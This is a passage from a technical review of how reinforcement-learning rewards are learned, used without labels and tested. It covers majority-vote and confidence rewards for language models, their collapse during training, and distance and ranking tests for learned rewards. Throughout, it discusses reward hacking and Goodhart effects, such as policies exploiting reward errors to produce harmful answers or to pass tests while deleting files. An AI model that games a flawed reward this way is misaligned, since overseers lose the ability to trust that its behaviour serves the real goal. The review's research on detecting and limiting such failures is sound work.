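- With human captions as good examples and the model's own captions as bad ones, it scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It also preferred captions that mentioned objects not in the image. This is the problem that Sun and van der Schaar had tried to avoid.

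Two versions of a reward network can score about the same on a benchmark and still have learned different rewards. Li and colleagues trained two versions of their network on different subsets of the altered captions. The versions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on one benchmark, but 72.0% and 78.4% at judging which answers contained invented details.

They also retrained the reward on a model's own captions, after an automatic check had marked those that mentioned absent objects. Selecting captions with this reward cut the share that mentioned such objects by 5.1 percentage points, but the reward scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% for the smallest caption-trained version. The check still relied on human labels for the objects in the images. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains a reward without labels to score each step of an answer, also concludes that a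 reward's measured accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness.

### Agreement among the model's answers

For maths problems with known answers, developers can give a reward of 1 for the right result and 0 otherwise. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the known answer with a majority vote, so their method needs only the questions:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question and extract the final result from each.
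2. Find the most common result.
3. Give each answer a reward of $$r(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if its result is the most common one,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$
4. Train the model on 32 of the answers, and repeat.

Suppose a model answers a problem ten times. Four answers are 12, three are 15, and the others are 7, 9 and 20. Each answer of 12 earns a reward of 1 because 12 is the most common, and the rest earn 0. If 12 is right, all ten rewards are correct. If 15 is right, the three correct answers earn 0, the same as 7, 9 and 20, while the four wrong answers of 12 earn 1.

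Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from a test, without the answers, and measured their accuracy on the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy rose for most other combinations of model and test, but Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

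Trained models could also do better than a majority vote among the original model's answers, because the method takes a new vote at every step and the votes can improve as the model does.

Majority voting depends on the most common answer usually being right. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues report that correct answers to complex problems are often in the minority. They propose using the model's reflection on its own answers instead.

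### Confidence in a single answer

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Confidence rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are, and they don't require a vote. Let $\pi_t$ be the probabilities for token $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens, and let $U$ give every token the same probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum p\log(p/q)$, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are equal. $H$ is entropy, as in maximum entropy IRL.

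| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,\pi_t)$ | Predictions far from an even spread |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Little uncertainty at each token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log\pi_t(y_t)$ | Likely tokens, on average |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | A likely answer as a whole |

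For example, with only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 0.69. At 90% and 10%, self-certainty rises to 0.51 and entropy falls to 0.33. Both changes increase the reward, regardless of which token is correct.

This sort of reward can still work well. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained models with self-certainty as the only reward. They matched models trained on known answers in maths, and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code.

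### Why training favours the first majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explained both the gains and the risks of these rewards. They started from the standard objective for training a language model on a reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The best policy under this objective is

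$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With the majority reward, $r$ is either 1 or 0. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every answer in the majority by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and rescales the total to 1. If the majority result has probability $p$ before a step that reaches this optimum, afterwards it has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

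Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model gives its most common answer 40% of the time, a second answer 35%, and various others 25%. The current policy becomes the new reference at each step.

| Result | At the start | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Second | 35% | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| All others | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The formula does not include the true answer. If the most common result is right, the model's accuracy rises from 40% to 93%. If the second most common result is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%, even though the average reward rises just as quickly.

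He and colleagues' theorem says that the probability of the initial majority result converges to 1. The final policy gives zero probability to every other result, while the different ways of reaching the majority result keep their relative probabilities. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The majority result never changes during training. This is plausible when the number of sampled answers is large.
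- Each training step makes the majority result more likely.

The theorem also shows how fast the probability left for other results shrinks. At each step, it is multiplied by a factor that approaches $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta = 1$. This rate assumes that each step reaches its optimum, as in the table. Real steps go only part of the way, and a probability that rises at each step could in principle level off below 1.

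The result also depends on updating the reference. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ would stop at 64%. A fixed reference gives almost no protection when the penalty is weak, since with $\beta = 0.1$ the limit would be 99.99%.

Confidence rewards have a similar effect. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's total probability and $\beta = 1$, the formula for the best policy squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% then go to about 46%, 36% and 18%. Because this process strengthens the model's existing preferences, He and colleagues call it sharpening.

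### Early gains and later collapse

To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first, training with majority votes matched or beat training with the true answers on three maths competitions. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while both the model and the rewards became less accurate.

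For five rewards, they then tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the batch size, the penalty and the number of answers per question. Performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination they found, training collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems.

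The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and self-certainty got worse slowly.
- The probability reward produced answers that were too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003.
- The two entropy rewards produced repetition. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.105, adding 100 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.058.

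He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 rounds each, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's most likely answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in whatever it had answered before. This supports the theory, although it is a small sample from one small model.

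The timing of the collapse varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already learned from examples of reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout the test. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using the time to collapse to choose a model for such training, and estimate that this takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than training on the true answers. Measuring the time to collapse still requires true answers, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, although they describe the measure as needing none.

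### Small datasets and gains from wrong answers

Sharpening doesn't always lead to collapse. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems, performance remained stable for all 600 steps, but with 512 or more it collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had moved half as far from its starting point as it had with 512. This suggests it learned to give certain answers to those problems without changing much in general.

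TTRL also uses small datasets at test time. He et al. trained the model on the 40 questions from the AMC 2023 competition, without their answers. The model's accuracy rose and then stayed stable, both on those questions and on AIME 2024.

The model improved on AIME and AMC even when it was trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes on those problems matched the true answers. In each of six runs, He and colleagues trained the model on a single problem where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. These two were a favourable choice because they were the two the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly.

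The gains may come from models first learning to present their answers in the correct format, an explanation that He and colleagues cite from earlier work. They can't come from learning the right answers to the training problems. Learning the format might also explain part of the improvement that Fan and colleagues got from an untrained reward network. In either case, a model can improve while its reward ranks wrong answers above right ones.

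### Using internal states to weight the votes

Two groups of answers can have the same vote count even if the model reached them in very different ways. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal states to decide how much to trust each vote.

The training algorithm converts rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example with ten answers, the four in the majority get an advantage of 1.22 and the other six get −0.82. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. SpeCal does not change the rewards, but adjusts the sizes of the advantages at two levels.

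For the whole group, SpeCal represents each answer by a vector of internal states, averaged over its tokens. It then measures how much the vectors vary, $m$, and in how many directions. If a share $p_k$ of the variation lies in direction $k$, the effective number of directions is

$$E = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Eight answers can vary in at most seven independent directions. If all the variation lies in one direction, $E = 1$, and if it is spread evenly over seven, $E = 7$. Dividing by the maximum gives a fraction $\eta$, and the group's weight is

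$$w = m\,\exp\Big(-\frac{(\eta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\Big),$$

where the designer chooses the preferred fraction $\mu$ and the tolerance $\tau$. Answers that are nearly identical provide little to compare, and answers that vary in too many unrelated directions may be noise. Both kinds of group get less weight.

For each answer in a group, SpeCal finds the main directions in which the other answers vary, and calculates how much of the answer's difference from their average lies in those directions. An answer that differs in a way none of the others do gets less weight. SpeCal leaves each answer out of its own comparison so that an unusual answer can't create the direction that supports it.

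Tang and colleagues tested SpeCal with two 8-billion-parameter models. On average, it beat the strongest other label-free method by 2.7 points on six maths benchmarks and by 1.1 points on three tests of general reasoning. In some settings it matched or beat training on true answers.

However, neither weight can be negative, so SpeCal never reverses the direction of an update. If the majority answer is wrong, training still makes it more likely, though by less when the weights are low, and the correct minority answer still has a negative advantage.

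### Checks outside the model

Some tasks have answers that a computer can check easily, without relying on the model's confidence. It can run a program against its tests or evaluate a proposed integral at several points. The proof checker Lean can verify in seconds a proof that took years to find. The systems that He and colleagues list as trained this way include AlphaProof, which practised on millions of maths problems that software had translated into formal statements. The researchers expect rewards from such checks to scale better than agreement or confidence, because a compiler remains just as reliable when the model improves.

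Their own experiment gives only indirect support for this. It used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4. A calculator could check the results perfectly, but He and colleagues had the model check its own answers to see whether it could take advantage of checking being easier than solving. They trained two Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles and compared the reward from self-checking with trajectory-level entropy and with the true result.

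Self-checking worked much better than the entropy reward. Around step 200, the accuracy of the rewards fell as the model produced wrong answers that passed its own checks, but it then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true success rate kept rising. A version of the smaller model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. Training this version worked with both checking prompts tested, while training the base version worked with only one.

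With outside checks, people don't have to judge each answer, but they still decide what to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rewards without human judges may still depend on references, rules or environments that people made. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

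Most of these checks also return only pass or fail, so a program that fails one test in a hundred gets the same zero as one that deletes the user's files. Scoring by the number of tests passed would give finer grades, but a program that passes 99 tests and deletes the files would still score above a harmless one that passes 98, unless someone had written a test for deletion.

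## From 2020 to 2026, testing whether a learned reward can be trusted

A reward can score recorded behaviour accurately and still fail in training. Training steers the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be rare in the recordings. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore argues for judging a reward by the policy it produces, not by its prediction error on the original data. A rising reward during training isn't reliable evidence either, since the average reward kept rising when the agreement rewards for language models collapsed.

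### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a small average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They measure error as the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards on the training data, divided by the true reward's range. They measure regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

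Suppose a robot earns 1 for each delivery and 0 for everything else, and a delivery takes two steps. The best policy then earns an average of 0.5 a step. One step in a thousand in the training data shows the robot parked in a tunnel. The learned reward wrongly gives 1 for being parked there, but is correct everywhere else, so its average error is only $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$. An agent trained on this reward drives to the tunnel and stays there, because the learned reward gives it 1 at every step. Its true reward is 0, so the learned reward is wrong by 1 at every step of this policy, and the regret is as high as it can be.

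A lower error would have prevented this. Fluri and colleagues proved that if the training data include every action in every state, some error is low enough to keep regret below any chosen limit $L$. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition on the error $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

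Here $D(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, so the rarest combination determines how small the error must be. In the tunnel example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a rarest share of 0.1%, keeping regret below 10% requires an error below about 0.00003, but the actual error was 30 times that. Realistic tasks have far rarer combinations, so the error must be proportionally smaller. Fluri and colleagues showed that this condition cannot be relaxed by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$.

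In practice, a developer trains until the error reaches some fixed value. For any such value, some data permit high regret. High regret is possible whenever a bad policy stays within states and actions that make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error, because the learned reward can be very wrong about all of them without exceeding that error.

Sometimes no choice of data helps. Suppose the permitted error is 0.001 and there are 1,000 bad policies that have no states and actions in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one gets 0.1% or less, which is within the permitted error. In the summary, Fluri argues that chatbots may have this problem, because harmful answers can be written in so many styles. One example is an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, which a reward model would probably never have seen in training.

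These worst-case results show that a reward with low error can be dangerous, but not that training is likely to produce one. Neural networks often do better than the worst case. However, reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with high reward, so it is more likely than a random test to find behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly.

### Penalties for leaving the data

As with majority votes, the best policy under the usual penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, and the learned reward for this answer is 20 when it should be 0. If the learned reward is correctly 0 for every other answer, its average error on the reference model's own answers is 0.00002. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the harmful answer's probability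 by about 485 million before rescaling, and the model ends up giving it 99.8% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ reduces this to about 2%, but an error of 40 would raise it to 99.8% again.

Fluri and colleagues proved that this problem is general. With a penalty, a low enough error guarantees a policy better than the reference, unless the reference was already the best choice under the true reward. But a penalty doesn't replace data about bad behaviour, because for any fixed error and penalty weight, data that contain too little of the worst behaviour still allow high regret. According to Fluri's summary, language models probably meet this condition, since they give most possible answers a tiny probability.

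The penalty's effect also depends on how often such large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the penalty works well if very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution). If they are more common (a heavy-tailed one), some policies earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future rewards may not be.

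### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned one with it directly, without training an agent. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same event are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. Two rewards with the same optimal policies can also look very different because of shaping or scale.

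Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both. Its first step removes shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state, each drawn at random. If shaping has raised the potential of $s'$, the reward for moving there goes up, but the average reward for leaving it goes down by a matching amount, so the two cancel. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

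For the delivery robot, we can treat each route as a single move from the same starting point and weight the three routes equally. The correlation alone then gives these distances from the true returns of 10, 6 and −10:

| Learned reward | Short | Long | Crash | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL, demonstrator with some crashes | 0 | −1.03 | −2.64 | 0.10 |
| D-REX, junction example | 0 | −2.20 | −4.39 | 0.17 |
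| Marks only the best route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Long route and crash swapped | 10 | −10 | 6 | 0.76 |

All four rewards make the short route optimal, so an agent trained on any of them would pass a performance test. The distance separates the rewards only because the test moves include crashes. If those moves covered only the short and long routes, the last reward would get a distance of 0, and so would one that gave 100 for a crash.

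Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, even in an environment with different transitions. The limit is

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ rises when the optimal policies often make moves that are rare in the test data. This is a loose limit. If every reward is 1 or −1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K$ has its lowest possible value of 1, a distance of 0.1 guarantees only that regret is at most 16, when it could never exceed 20.

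In experiments, the distance was more useful than the limit suggests. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn rewards for a simulated maze, measured each reward's distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on them. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which is the same as the true reward except that it is higher near a false goal behind the wall. The last two columns show true returns.

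| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Agent trained alongside | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.19 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | – | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.05 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 |

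Rewards with small distances produced good agents, except for Mirage. Mirage scored better than any learned reward when tested on random moves, because those moves almost never reached the false goal. Adding an expert's moves to the random ones revealed the flaw in Mirage, because the combined policy often got round the wall and then wandered off.

### Impossible moves

EPIC's first step can be unreliable when the reward comes from a neural network. It samples the state and the next state independently, so it evaluates the reward on moves that can't happen, such as a household robot jumping across a room. No training data cover these moves, so the network's outputs for them may be arbitrary.

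Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, fixed this with a new distance, DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment. In a simulated arm-reaching task, agents trained on a reward fitted to labels scored 82.3, and agents trained on one fitted to preferences scored 32.8. With random test moves, EPIC still put the preference-fitted reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the label-fitted reward). DARD put them in the right order (0.064 for the preference-fitted reward and 0.050 for the label-fitted one). In a second task, where an agent dodged bouncing balls, EPIC gave a distance of 0.690 for a reward that trained agents very well, and DARD gave 0.028.

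DARD assumes that the environment won't change much after testing. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable when neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

Some shifts of reward between possible next states also leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but neither distance removes them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced distances that remove these shifts too. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment, and it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the worst possible regret. It is therefore the distance that most directly measures whether a reward ranks worse behaviour below better behaviour.

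All these distances need the true reward, which is available in benchmarks but not in real use. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, since a result is more likely to be right if several methods agree on it. But methods that use the same data can make the same mistakes. Researchers still test against known rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories, because training agents in its environments would take too many resources.

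### Training a new agent on the finished reward

In the AIRL rows of the maze table, the agents trained alongside the rewards did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed, so the result depends on which agent the researchers test. It can also depend on training details, since Fu and colleagues had reported much better results for the state-only version in their own maze.

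McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this kind of failure in rewards learned from simulated preferences. Using the running robot HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of data collection, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for 50 tests.

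With more practice, the original agents improved but the new agents got worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent supplies mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward learns little about the stages between bad and good behaviour that a beginner has to go through. This is a concern for every method that learns mainly from competent demonstrators, although the experiment tested only learning from preferences.

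A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside it, so their behaviour put few constraints on the reward there, and single networks sometimes gave it falsely high values. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because five networks rarely make the same error in the same place. The original agents' scores hardly changed, so testing only those agents would have hidden both the problem and the improvement.

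A new agent can also fail because its own training went badly. Even when it succeeds, as in AIRL's transfer tests, its success doesn't show that the reward ranks bad outcomes correctly.

### Checking against automatically ranked policies

In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a test that needs neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning on the candidate reward. It needs pairs of trajectories from the same starting state, one from an expert and one from a worse policy. The test builds a series of policies between the two and checks whether the candidate reward puts them in order:

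1. Estimate from the expert's trajectories how valuable each action is in each state.
2. Clone the worse policy.
3. Shift the clone gradually towards actions with higher estimated value, and save $K$ policies along the way.
4. Run each saved policy from the recorded starting states, and add up the candidate reward.
5. Compute the rank correlation between these totals and the order in which the policies were saved.

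The result, PPAC, is 1 if the candidate orders the policies perfectly and −1 if it reverses their order. Wang and colleagues proved that each exact shift improves the policy, whereas D-REX only assumes that more noise makes a policy worse. Their proof assumes that the expert is optimal, and with few trajectories the estimated values may be too inaccurate for the guarantee to hold.

They tested five hand-made rewards on HalfCheetah and on ten versions of a grid task in which the agent fetches a key and opens a door. The grid tests used five trajectories per policy and $K = 5$, while the HalfCheetah tests used 50 trajectories per policy and $K = 20$. The pairwise score in the table measures only whether a reward scores the expert's trajectories higher. The noise version replaces the gradual shifts with D-REX's added noise.

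| Candidate reward | Pairwise, grid | Noise, grid | PPAC, grid | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

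The pairwise score didn't distinguish between the first four rewards. PPAC ranked all five in the intended order on both tasks, with the first two tied. The noise version scored the true reward lower than a reward with an irrelevant bonus.

Wang and colleagues did not test any learned rewards, and the method still depends on someone knowing which trajectories are better. It also checks a reward only on behaviour that falls between the worse policy's and the expert's. If the worse policy always takes the long route and the expert always takes the short one, a reward function that gives 10 for the short route, 6 for the long one and 100 for a crash still gets a perfect score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with a high score can be trusted only within the range of the trajectories.

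### Goodhart's law and when to stop

Another approach accepts that the reward is imperfect and limits how hard the agent optimises it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in small generated environments, including grids, trees and random ones. They drew pairs of random reward functions, using one as the true reward and blends of the two as imperfect rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, optimising beyond a certain point reduced the true return. This figure depends on how they blended the rewards, so it does not show how often learned rewards fail.

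Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies make each policy a point in a many-sided solid, and its return is a linear function of its position. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the imperfect reward fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true return rises at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

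For the delivery robot, the solid is a triangle whose corners are the three routes. Suppose the learned reward gives returns of 8 for the short route, 10 for the long route and −10 for a crash. It then ranks the two good routes in the wrong order.

| Stage | Short | Long | Crash | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Crashes reach zero | 47% | 53% | 0% | 9.1 | 7.9 |
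| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10.0 | 6.0 |

At first the agent mostly learns to avoid crashes, which raises both rewards. Once it no longer crashes, it can increase the learned reward only by taking the long route instead of the short one, which lowers the true return.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops training before such a turn can do harm. The designer specifies the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the learned and true reward vectors, after removing the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies. Training stops when the gain in learned return per unit of distance moved drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the learned reward vector. In the example, the angle is 16 degrees and the threshold is 4.3. The gain per unit of distance is 15.6 on the way to the edge and 1.4 along it, so the agent stops at the edge with a true return of 7.9.

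The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop as soon as any true reward within the declared angle might fall. If the learned returns above had been exactly right, stopping would have reduced the return from 10 to 9.1. If the designer had declared an angle of 5 degrees, the threshold would have been below 1.4 and the agent would have continued to the end. The angle is a human judgement, like a declared limit on regret.

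### Limiting which states the agent visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replaced the angle with the correlation between the learned and true rewards, measured on the behaviour of a base policy. They proved that a penalty on changes in the states and actions an agent encounters can prevent it from doing worse than this base policy. Nearly all penalties that consider only changes in its choice of actions fail to guarantee this. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the controller's choices, but gradually moves the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

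The form of the penalty matters too. The penalty here is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the usual penalty as behaviour becomes unusual. For a policy that always does something the base policy does one time in a million, the usual penalty is 14 and this one is about 1,000. The table shows true returns, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Insulin |
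|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Imperfect reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Usual penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The new penalty did better than the usual one on all three tasks, though on the pandemic task it achieved little of what was possible with the true reward. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the highest true return. Their theory suggests a weight, but computing it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward.

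*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the agent to do well under the worst-case reward among those with a specified correlation to the learned reward. In five environments, this gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the correlation doesn't constrain the reward in states that the base policy never visits, so the guarantee covers only policies that also avoid those states.

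*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present situation even when its reward contains little of that information. A reward that passed its tests with one agent may therefore need testing again before a more capable agent trains on it.
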